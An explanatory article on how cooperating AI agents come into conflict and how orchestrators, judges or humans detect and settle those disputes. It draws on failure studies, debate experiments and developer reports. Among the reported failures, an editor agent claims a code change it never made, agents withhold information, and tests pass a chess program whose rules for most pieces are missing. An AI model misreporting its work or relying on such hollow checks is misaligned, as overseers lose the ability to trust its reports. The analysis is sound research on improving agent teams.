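# Resolving conflicts between cooperating AI agents: detection, arbitration by an orchestrator, and escalation to a human

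## What counts as a conflict between cooperating agents, and who can settle it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, and reads the result. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that work on one task and exchange messages or share files, memory or other state. Developers build these systems mainly because several agents can search or write code at the same time. When all the agents work for one principal (the person or organisation that set the task), their interests are not opposed in the way a buyer's and a seller's are. They still produce answers, edits and plans that contradict each other, and someone or something then has to decide which to use.

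### What a team of agents looks like

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post from Anthropic, describes a fairly typical team. A user asks, for example, for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents, each with its own part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent either starts more of them or writes the answer. The subagents are workers, and the lead agent is an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts, and accepts, rejects or combines the results.

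Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the same picture in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They define a system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the topology (which agents can send messages to which) and Ω the orchestration policy. Each agent keeps a history h of its actions and observations. At each step, it uses that history to choose an action, α = π(h), receives an observation o from the environment, and adds both to h. Nothing in this loop copies one agent's history into another's, so one agent can learn about another only through messages or visible changes in the environment, and a message leaves out most of the sender's history.

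The same researchers compare four topologies. In an independent team, workers report to an aggregator and never communicate with each other. In a centralized team, each worker exchanges messages only with the orchestrator, while in a decentralized team all agents can message each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator plus some direct links between workers. The orchestration policy sets how outputs combine, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds and when the work stops. By making the first two choices, a designer sets a procedure for disputes, perhaps without realizing it. In the independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joined the workers' outputs end to end without comparing them, so two contradictory findings would both have appeared in the final answer.

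A trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, actions, tool results and final output. When users complained that agents missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not see why, so they added full tracing.

### A refund that two agents disagree about

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a $200 refund on a coffee machine. A support agent reads the conversation and proposes the refund. A policy agent reads the shop's terms, which allow refunds "within 30 days", sees that the customer paid 35 days ago, and concludes that the terms forbid the refund. The machine took nine days to arrive, so the customer has had it for 26 days. An orchestrator receives both recommendations and must pay, refuse, or pass the question on.

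Two agents are in conflict when their answers, actions, plans or claims are incompatible. Here, the shop cannot both pay and refuse. *Towards a Systematic Repository of Knowledge About Managing Collaborative Design Conflicts* (Klein, 1999) used nearly the same definition for teams of human engineers, describing conflicts as incompatibilities between design decisions or goals. Neither definition requires anyone to argue or notice the conflict. If the support agent had paid the customer before the policy agent logged its opinion, there would still have been a conflict. A silent conflict is one that no agent states and no automatic check reports.

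### Why agents with one goal still conflict

Many conflicts between cooperating agents arise because the agents have different information. For example, a support agent may know the delivery date because the customer mentioned it, while a policy agent has only the payment record. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes tasks with this structure, adapted from the "hidden profile" experiments in social psychology. Every agent receives some shared facts and a few that no other agent has. No agent can find the right option from its own facts, and nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. A single agent with all the facts can solve each task, so a team that fails has failed to share information, and better reasoning by each member would not have been enough.

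Two agents can also interpret the same instruction differently. "Within 30 days", for example, could mean 30 days from payment or from delivery. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Other instructions leave a choice out. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of two subagents building parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes the bird and the other the background, and their visual styles clash. Both agents followed their instructions, but each had to pick a style to draw anything, and neither could see the other's pick.

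An agent's information about shared state can also go out of date. In an example from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent renames a field in an API (the interface through which one program calls another) while a second agent writes code for the old name, which was correct when it looked. Agents often have changes open at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on a curated set of 33,596 code changes proposed by agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. How much harm this overlap does depends on choices that *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) groups into four kinds: when each agent acts, what it can see of the others' work, whether the agents can talk, and how their changes become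 one final version. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents*, a later post from Cognition, that manager agents also wrongly assume they share state with the agents they have started.

Agents with different roles can conflict even when they have the same facts. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) simulated a network of computers and sensors that together maintained a map of vehicle traffic. The best choice for a processing computer was a set of sensors spread widely over its area, with a good mix of types, while the best choice for a sensor was the nearest processing computer, because a short distance meant fewer communication problems. These aims differed even though the computers and sensors belonged to one system with one purpose. The same is true of a support agent prompted to keep customers happy and a policy agent prompted to guard the terms. More facts about a case won't remove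 the difference between their aims, so somebody has to decide how much each aim counts.

When a mismatch like these ruins the result, it is a coordination failure, which comes from how the agents interact and not from any single agent's lack of skill. Practitioners at Cognition advised ruling out, by default, any design in which agents do not share their context or their implicit decisions can collide. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025), a position paper, treats conflicts as inherent in such systems and argues for dedicated mechanisms to manage them. The two approaches can be combined. Letting only one agent write can prevent many collisions over files, but it would not prevent the refund dispute, which exists before any agent has written anything.

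### Four kinds of conflict

Agents can conflict over an answer, as when one gives 1912 as the year of a treaty and another gives 1913. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for a "consensus judge" that decides whether two answers really differ. Aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasings count as agreement. A different name, date or number counts as disagreement, and so does an answer that only partly overlaps with another. The refund case is also a conflict over an answer, namely whether the terms allow the refund, and a payment depends on the result.

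Agents can also conflict over a shared file or resource. If two agents edit the same lines, the program that merges their changes cannot keep both, and it reports the conflict. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies a conflict that is harder to detect, in which each agent's change passes its tests alone and the merge reports no clash in the text, but the combined program fails. Agents also conflict over resources other than files. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, lists "lock starvation", in which an agent keeps waiting for something that others hold, among the failures of coding agents. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) uses a case from a power grid.

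A conflict over the plan or the division of work arises when two agents claim the same job, or when one plans to replace a component that another plans to extend. Examples include Sarkar's "redundant rediscovery" and Anthropic's two workers on the supply chains of 2025. Such conflicts are easy to fix before work starts, but harder afterwards. Klein reports that human teams on Boeing's 767-F project often discovered design conflicts days to months after they arose, and typically had to redo 25–30% of the design work.

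The last kind of conflict is over whether the task is finished. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and Yan reports that the pair often goes through several cycles, with the reviewer finding new bugs each time. Many of these bugs are real, averaging two per proposed change, and about 58% of those are severe. But some findings fall outside what the user asked for, and a coding agent that accepts every one may never stop. Cognition therefore had the coding agent filter the findings against the user's instructions. Agents can also make the opposite error and stop too early. In what Sarkar calls "race-to-close", one agent marks a task as done while another still has work to do on it.

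### Before language models

Computer scientists worked on these problems long before language-model agents existed. Smith's contract net dealt with the division of work. A computer with a task, the "manager", announces it, idle computers that could do it send bids, and the manager compares the bids and awards the contract. Any machine can be manager for one task and contractor for another, so the network needs no central controller. The machines cooperate because none of them has enough information to solve the whole problem. Klein (1991), in *Supporting conflict resolution in cooperative design systems*, addressed the disputes themselves. Drawing on studies of how groups of people solve problems, Klein claimed that skill at resolving conflicts exists separately from skill at design. The resulting program stored general advice for each class in a taxonomy of conflicts and turned it into specific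 advice for the case at hand. A team that appoints a separate judge agent today relies on much the same assumption.

Older agents communicated in small formal languages. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) describes fixed message types such as "inform", "request" and "propose", with vocabularies and parsers that handled open-ended tasks poorly. A language model can make some sense of almost any message, so two agents can now argue about a refund or a coding style without a programmer first writing a protocol, though they are somewhat less predictable. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts classical agents, which followed structured bargaining rules and calculated their offers, with agents built on language models, which persuade, reframe and appeal to fairness, making the outcome harder to analyse. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes the old vision of cooperating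 specialists as revived at industrial scale, largely without its formal guarantees. An orchestrator built on a language model may simply favour the better-written message, whereas a manager in a contract net ranked bids by a procedure that a programmer had specified.

### Who can decide

An arbiter is whoever has authority to decide a dispute. Roughly in order of increasing resource use, the arbiter can be a fixed rule, the agents themselves, an orchestrator or separate judge agent, or a person. Similar sequences predate language models. *Conflict resolution in collaborative facility design* proposed that disputes between facility designers go first to direct negotiation, then to third-party mediation, and finally to arbitration.

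A fixed rule, such as "the policy agent always wins", takes almost no effort to apply and gives the same result every time. Another is "only one agent may write". Yan reports that multi-agent systems work best today under that rule, with the other agents reading, reviewing and advising. But a fixed rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. If the policy agent always wins, a customer who has had the machine for 26 days is turned away without anyone checking the delivery date.

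The agents have the most information about their own work, so they can sometimes settle a dispute themselves. The support agent can tell the policy agent when the machine arrived, and that may end the dispute. But debate takes many more calls to a language model. By Kim and colleagues' accounting, n agents that debate for d rounds, with up to k steps each, make on the order of d × n × k calls, against k for one agent alone. Three agents, two rounds and five steps come to about 30 calls instead of 5. Multi-agent systems are already expensive to run. Anthropic's use about 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) as an ordinary chat. Agents can also persuade each other of a wrong answer. If all or most of them agree on it, the result is a false consensus, which is worse than an open dispute in one respect, because nothing prompts anyone to check the answer again.

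An orchestrator can read both sides and usually has the user's original request, but it has less of the detail than the agents because it works from their reports. A separate judge agent may have even less. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* includes a prompt for a "moderator" that steps in when agents disagree. The moderator reviews the question and the agents' answers from every round, picks the most likely answer, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The prompt supplies no new evidence, so the moderator adds only a second opinion. Using an orchestrator adds about as much overhead as leaving the agents to settle conflicts themselves. Kim and colleagues measured a coordination overhead of 285% for centralized teams and 263% for decentralized ones, relative to one agent working alone. Those figures cover whole tasks, and one ruling on two finished reports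 could well add less overhead than a long debate.

A person can know things that nobody wrote down, such as why the shop chose 30 days, and can have the authority to change the rule as well as apply it. Klein's 1999 paper describes a system that ranked possible resolutions to each conflict and let a human designer pick one or write another. But agents work in seconds, while a person may take hours to reply, and meanwhile the run either waits or carries on without the answer. Asking a person also takes up their attention, and Yan writes that people who use many agents already find management, planning and review to be the bottleneck.

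Escalation means passing a decision to an arbiter with more authority, information or skill, and it can skip levels. In the refund case, the orchestrator could first ask the two agents to exchange what they know. That would take a few messages and reveal the delivery date, but it would not settle what "within 30 days" means. If the shop has given no further instructions, more discussion among agents that have all read the same sentence is unlikely to help, and the question should go to someone at the shop who can say when the 30 days begin.

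## How agent teams fail: findings from failed runs

Real runs are messier than the refund dispute, where two agents made plainly contradictory recommendations. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied traces averaging more than 15,000 lines from open-source agent teams that failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 modes, which they called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

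### Fourteen failure modes from seven systems

Two of the seven systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code, using a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. For AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the researchers built their own team of one supervisor and a specialist agent for each app. They used AG2, a toolkit, to build agents that solve maths problems together. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b, all old by the standards of late 2026.

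Six experts started from 150 traces, taken from five of the systems, and had no list of failures to look for. Each spent more than 20 hours describing what went wrong, and they stopped when new traces no longer revealed new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled traces separately, five at a time, and after each round they discussed their differences and rewrote the definitions. By the end they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

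κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random, each with their usual frequency. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So 0.88 is high, although these annotators had just spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. Kappa was 0.79 in a further round on two systems that were not used to build the list.

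It was impractical for people to read 15,000 lines per trace for all 1,642 traces, so OpenAI's o1 model annotated the full set, using the definitions and some human-labelled examples. In a test against the experts, o1 gave the same label 94% of the time. Much of that agreement could be luck, because most failure modes are absent from most traces and two annotators will often agree on "absent" by chance. The kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was wrong. Of the 1,642 traces, 1,432 have no labels except o1's.

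The shares below come from the third version of the paper.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
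| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifying partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, still gives different figures for the three groups, roughly 42%, 37% and 21%.

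The 14 shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of the failures found rather than the fraction of runs with that problem. They also depend heavily on the mix of models the agents used. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, o1 found about seven failures per run when the agents used CodeLlama-7b, but only about two and a half when they used the larger Qwen model. Agents ignored each other's input in 82 of 200 CodeLlama runs and in 14 of 200 Qwen runs. A designer can use MAST as a checklist, but I would not expect a new system to reproduce its percentages.

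### Failures that create, hide or prolong a conflict

Five of the modes bear directly on conflict, and together they make up about a quarter of the failures found.

The first failure is withholding information. In one AppWorld run, the phone agent had the login documentation, including the required username format. It didn't pass this on to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask for it. The login failed repeatedly, and the task failed as a result. Neither agent made a claim that the other could dispute, so an arbiter that waited for a disagreement would not have intervened.

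Withheld information has a share of only 0.85%, but that figure is somewhat doubtful because similar failures received different labels. In two HyperAgent runs, one on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib and the other on the code checker Pylint, the navigator worked out a possible fix but sent the planner only code snippets. The researchers labeled the Matplotlib run as withheld information and the Pylint run as acting against one's own reasoning, which has a share of 13.2%. In both runs, an arbiter would see a planner that lacks a solution its own worker has found. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automatic annotator may confuse failures with similar symptoms, and some withheld information is probably counted in the larger category.

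Agents can also receive the right information and ignore it. In one run of a peer-review system for maths problems, agents had to work out how many hours of work a painter had left, given 12 rooms at seven hours each and five already finished. One agent answered 14, having subtracted the finished work twice. A second agent correctly answered 49. The first agent reviewed this solution, rated its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10, confirmed that 49 hours remained, and objected to a calculation error that did not exist. It then gave its final answer as 14. The conflict was visible and the first agent had checked the other's arithmetic, but it never compared the result with its own.

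Failure to ask for clarification is more common, at 6.8%. In one case, a user wanted five-star ratings for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, the supervisor searched the stored passwords, and the team used a password as the token. The researchers had instructed the app agents to ask the supervisor whenever something was unclear, but an agent can follow that instruction only if it notices that it is guessing.

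A team can also stop before resolving a contradiction. In a HyperAgent run on the web framework Flask, the editor reported changing a method that it had not changed. The executor's test then failed because the method did not recognize the new parameter. The test result contradicted the editor's report, creating a conflict over whether the task was finished that anyone could have settled by opening the file.

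Finally, a check can pass work that it should have rejected. MetaGPT's agents wrote a chess program with movement rules only for pawns and a comment saying that the other pieces still needed theirs. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each checked that the program allowed one legal move, but none tried an illegal move. If a reviewer had objected that the rules were missing, the programmer could have pointed to the tests, and an orchestrator that trusted the tests would have wrongly sided with the programmer.

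Some of these failures do more damage than others. In a comparison of successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, withheld information appeared only in failed runs, while incorrect verification also appeared in 17–20% of the successful ones. But judging by the percentages, each system was probably run about 30 times, so withheld information would have appeared in only one run of each, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

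### What redesigning the team gained

Counting failures does not reveal what caused them. Cemri and colleagues changed the design of two systems while keeping the same model, which should help if the design is to blame.

The first was the AG2 maths team, tested on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, school-level exercises altered to confuse models. One change was a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer. The other was a new team of three: a problem solver, a coder, and a verifier. Only the verifier could end the conversation. Under its prompt, it was to choose the answer with the best evidence or start more discussion if the answers differed.

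With GPT-4, accuracy over six repetitions averaged 84.75% for the original team, 89.75% with the better prompt, and 85.50% with the new team. The new team's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, the figures were 84.25%, 89.00% and 88.83%, and both improvements were statistically significant. Appointing an arbiter therefore did no better than rewriting the prompt, and with GPT-4 it did not clearly improve accuracy.

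In ChatDev, the researchers noticed the chief product officer ending discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all of the user's constraints. They rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. Success on a set of 32 small programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. They also turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of steps into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the code satisfied every review, or when it reached a limit on rounds. Success with the loop was 40.6%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, ChatDev's score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the loop.

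People who cite the paper usually quote these results as gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. On 32 tasks, that is a rise from 8 working programs to 11 and 13, so a few lucky runs could account for much of the difference. The first change both clarified authority and made testing tougher, so its result doesn't show which of the two helped. Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 programs, and the researchers say the improvements are not substantial.

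"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" still concludes that better models alone won't be enough, because organizations of capable people also fail when their structure is bad. Its own comparisons support a weaker claim, that design and model both matter. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many in verification, perhaps because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing. The gap between CodeLlama and Qwen, with the design held fixed, is at least as striking.

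### Failed debates compared with successful ones

MAST mostly describes failed runs, and a mistake that is common in those may be just as common in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the source of the judge and moderator prompts described earlier, addresses this problem for debates. In each debate, three, five or seven agents first answered a question alone and gave a confidence score. They then read one another's answers and reasoning and could revise their own, normally for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator usually chose the answer. The questions covered finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming, and "multi-hop" problems, which require combining facts from several documents. The agents ran on open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

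Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond the first round of debate. The researchers labelled these 3,211 debates using their own taxonomy, and most received several labels. In 94.9%, the agents failed to recover, meaning that one made an error and the group missed a chance to correct it. In 83.4%, they handled consensus badly, for instance by agreeing before anyone had checked the answer. Poor information sharing appeared in only 29 debates, and stubborn refusal to revise in only five. These agents almost never held out against each other, and the errors that survived were usually shared by the group.

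For comparison, the researchers examined 500 debates from the six non-programming datasets that had gone past the first round and ended with a correct answer. Of these debates, 91.2% contained at least one error.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
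| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

Agents made reasoning errors equally often in successful and failed debates. The largest gap was in one kind of recovery failure, where agents kept a mistaken interpretation of the question after someone had offered a correction or a competing interpretation. This occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Premature consensus occurred in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones.

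I think success probably depends more on repairing mistakes than on avoiding them, but the table overstates the case for this, for two reasons. First, a recovery failure is defined as failing to repair an error or keep the better-supported answer. Debates that end with the right answer usually don't contain such a failure, so some of the gap is built into the label. Second, the language model that labelled the debates was told which ones had failed and had to explain why, but it was not told the outcome of the successful ones. The researchers mention this difference and interpret only large gaps. The equal rates of reasoning faults are some reassurance, since a model that simply reported more faults in failed debates should have reported more of those too.

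Human annotators checked part of the labelling. Before seeing the taxonomy, three annotators described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels. When annotators used the taxonomy, the automatic labels matched their agreed labels with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms; 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for the broad groups and 0.84 for the detailed labels. These results are good evidence that the labels describe the debates well, but they don't show that preventing a given error would have made the answer correct.

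The errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. In that round, reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common. Agents that had reached a premature consensus were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as agents in comparable debates. The researchers trained an early-warning model on such patterns, though they say that one error following another does not prove that the first caused the second.

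### Wrong majorities and outnumbered correct agents

A team that settles disputes by discussion relies on the better answer winning. The same researchers tested whether it does by comparing the first-round majority answer with the final answer.

The first majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and roughly a third of those recovered. It was right in the other 39%, and about nine in ten of those stayed right. Debate therefore corrected more answers than it spoiled (20.7% of all debates against 3.6%), but the most common outcome, at 40.6%, was a wrong majority that stayed wrong.

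The results are worse when a minority of agents had the right answer from the start. Their answer became the final one in 5.8% of all debates and lost in 13.5%. In principle, these conflicts should be the easiest to settle well, because the correct answer has already been proposed and someone only has to pick it.

Results differed greatly by subject. On the ethics questions, the group overrode a correct minority in 28.8% of debates and accepted a correct minority's answer in 1.9%. On the medical questions, 56.2% of debates recovered from a wrong first majority. The researchers link this to more evidence-based discussion, but many of these recoveries probably came from agents that found or changed an answer later, rather than from a lone correct agent persuading the others. About half of the medical debates included an agent that at some point gave no answer, and an initially correct minority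 prevailed in only 0.4%.

Correct minorities did worse in larger teams. They won in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4% with three agents, compared with 2.5% and 17.7% with seven. A single dissenter faces two opponents in a team of three, but may face six in a team of seven, all reporting the same answer with high confidence. Confidence is also little help in telling who is right. It rose by an average of 10.5 points during debates that ended wrongly and 5.5 points during those that ended correctly. By the last round, it averaged 89 out of 100 in the debates that ended wrongly and 93 in those that ended correctly.

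### Evidence, team size, roles and hierarchy

The researchers tested which design choices reduced failures by comparing pairs of set-ups that differed in one respect and answered the same questions. This is stronger evidence than a count of labels, because the researchers chose the set-ups themselves and neither set-up in a pair got easier questions.

Access to evidence had by far the largest effect. On two sets of multi-hop questions, letting agents retrieve supporting documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and reduced premature consensus and mistaken interpretations. This would make sense if many of the disputes were between guesses, since agents could only judge which answer seemed more plausible until they had a document to check.

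Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but this was roughly offset because they more often suppressed a correct minority or failed to find an answer after an agent had abstained. Adding a supervisor, who could question the agents and make the final decision, reduced the number of debates that swung back and forth between answers, but not the number that ended wrongly. This may be because a supervisor can stop an argument without knowing who is right.

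Assigning roles such as "skeptic" and "verifier" had no detectable effect either. Teams with roles did score higher than teams given only the question on the two multi-hop sets, but the roles included an "evidence reader" with access to the documents, and that access seems to explain most of the gain. On one set, three agents scored 39% with the question alone, 71% with roles, and 74% with documents and no roles. On the other, the scores were 18%, 39% and 53%. Giving the documents to only part of the team seems to have lost some of their benefit. A designer who sees a gain from specialized roles should check whether the roles also changed which agents could see what.

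These findings all come from debates, where agents exchange answers to a question with a known solution. The researchers say that their corpus does not fully capture software development, heavy tool use, or long tasks in which agents interact mainly through files and shared memory. Poor information sharing almost never appeared, perhaps because every agent in a debate reads every other agent's answer. Two coding agents working in separate copies of a project do not automatically see each other's work.

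### What developers report

Some evidence on those other settings comes from people who build and use agent frameworks. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from 21 popular GitHub projects. They used a language model to select 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, then kept 944 after manual review.

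Orchestration and execution was the largest category, with 22.0% of the 944 issues. It includes 62 issues about coordination and handing work from one agent to another, and 40 about steps that ran in the wrong order. Developers described a sub-agent that could not hand control back to the main agent, a sequence that stopped after its first agent, and a set of parallel tasks that repeated forever because the agent meant to combine the results never ran. Memory and shared state came next, with 14.7%. In one report, the second agent in a sequence often could not see what the first had stored. Communication problems in the narrow sense, such as malformed messages and dropped connections, made up only 2.6%.

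Rehman and colleagues conclude that most of the orchestration issues came from weak coordination between agents, not from the limits of individual agents. This matches the debate study's finding, but the two studies measure quite different kinds of failure. A lost handoff is usually an ordinary software fault that a developer can fix in the framework's code, whereas premature consensus can happen even when the framework works perfectly. People also file issues when something visibly breaks, so false consensus would be rare in this dataset even if it were common in practice.

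The filtering raises a further doubt, which makes the ranking of categories safer to use than the exact percentages. In a random pilot sample of 500 issues, two of the researchers judged 102 (about 20%) to be about multi-agent problems, but the full process kept only about 4%. Either the final review applied a much stricter test or it lost many relevant issues.

The reports are most useful for the conflicts that debates cannot produce. One developer found that events from agents running in parallel could arrive interleaved, so an agent might act on a jumbled history. Another found that when parallel agents updated the same session, the framework did not combine their updates correctly, and some agents' contributions were missing from the final state. This conflict was fully silent, because an orchestrator that read only the final state could not have detected that there was anything to resolve.

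## Detecting a disagreement

A version check would have exposed those missing session updates. Each agent notes the version number of the record it reads and sends that number back with its change. If another agent has since changed the record, the numbers don't match and the system refuses the write. A mismatch is about the most reliable sign of conflict a team can have, because nobody has to understand either change to detect it. The other signs need more interpretation. From roughly most to least reliable, they are different final answers, contradictory statements in messages, answers that keep changing, and agents' reported confidence.

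### Version checks, merges and tests

A version check takes one comparison per write. It catches every change based on an out-of-date copy, as long as all writes go through it. But it also blocks harmless changes, such as when two agents add unrelated entries to the same list. A merge compares the changes line by line, so it reports fewer harmless overlaps, but it misses conflicts between edits in different places.

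Tests can find those clashes because they run the combined program. They take anything from seconds to hours, and they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. A failed test could also mean an ordinary bug. To tell the difference, a designer can run the tests three times instead of once, on each agent's change alone and then on both together. If each change passes alone and the combination fails, the changes are probably in conflict.

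None of this helps with the refund dispute, where the two recommendations arrive in separate messages and there is no shared file to check.

### Different final answers

Comparing answers works only if two agents have answered the same question, so the team must do that part of the work twice. Teams that divide a task usually avoid this duplication, so most of their output has nothing to be compared with. Agents can also miss a disagreement when they compare answers. In 55 of the 3,211 failed debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the agents treated different names, dates or values as the same answer.

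When agents answer the same question independently, disagreement is a sign that they are more likely to be wrong. The standard debates in that study ended as soon as the agents agreed. Groups that agreed in the first round were right about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds. Much of this gap probably comes from easy questions, which agents tend to get right and agree on. Comparing answers would not have caught the errors in first-round agreements, almost one in five of which were wrong.

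Another version uses less computation and needs only one answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer, then measures how unlikely the text is according to the second model, or how uncertain that model's predictions are. The check takes a single pass because the second model generates no text. On general knowledge, trivia and school maths questions, it detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

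### Contradictions in messages

Agents often contradict each other in messages long before they produce final answers, so reading the messages can reveal a conflict over the plan while it is still easy to fix. However, using a language model to compare all the agents' claims adds calls throughout the run, and a team of seven has 21 pairs of agents to compare. Reading messages also misses choices that no agent wrote down, such as the art styles chosen by two agents building a Flappy Bird clone.

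Language models are fairly good at spotting contradictions when asked to. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding contradictory requirements to 100 detailed writing instructions. For example, one instruction asks for an email of exactly five sentences and then for at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 87.3%.

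These scores are less impressive than they look. About half the instructions in each test had a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would score about 67%. All the tests also used the same 100 conflict-free instructions, and Claude's scores are consistent with finding nearly every conflict but also wrongly reporting a conflict in 26 of those 100. An orchestrator that stopped work at every reported conflict would often stop it unnecessarily.

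### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

He et al. then gave models the contradictory instructions as ordinary tasks, without asking about conflicts. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o wrote a response without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models at this, told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it acknowledged the conflict and chose a resolution itself.

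Noticing a conflict and reporting it are separate abilities, and a team needs both. If a worker receives contradictory instructions from two colleagues and quietly follows one of them, the rest of the team doesn't learn of the conflict, even if the worker noticed it. The choice may also be fairly arbitrary. In He and colleagues' tests, models were more likely to satisfy whichever of two conflicting requirements came later in the instruction, so the order in which messages arrive could determine which one the worker follows.

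A prompt can get a model to raise most conflicts in its instructions, but it can also lead to needless questions. In tests, telling GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them cut the share of contradictory instructions it answered without comment from 97% to 4%. But it also asked for clarification on 40% of instructions that had no conflict. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share answered without comment fell from 93% to 16%, and the model asked for clarification on 22% of instructions that had no conflict. Both models are old, and each test used one user's instruction rather than messages between agents.

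That prompt made models stop and ask. A worker could instead list any contradictions in its report and carry on with reversible work, so a false alarm would take the orchestrator a moment to read and would not halt the run. *ConInstruct* did not test this, but it seems worth trying before a prompt that makes every worker more cautious.

### Changing answers and stated confidence

A group whose answer keeps switching has probably not resolved its dispute. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports such oscillation in 28.7% of failed debates and 14.4% of successful ones. Oscillation is easy to track if the system already records each agent's answer. But some switches are useful corrections, and tracking them will miss a group that agrees on a wrong answer and keeps it. It also detects problems late, because no answer can change before the second round, when many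 agents first settle on a wrong one.

Stated confidence takes only a few extra words to collect, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Agents end nearly as confident when the group is wrong as when it is right, as the figures on failed debates showed. Their confidence also rose after they changed an answer, by an average of 10.6 points in debates that ended correctly and 7.4 points in those that ended wrongly.

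*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found something similar in maths problems. When asked for structured confidence ratings, models effectively used only two values, and the error rate was indistinguishable between them. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) found errors that the ratings missed, but providers of closed models do not usually give access to that activity. Acting on the probe's warnings was also difficult, because prompting the model again fixed wrong solutions and broke correct ones at similar rates.

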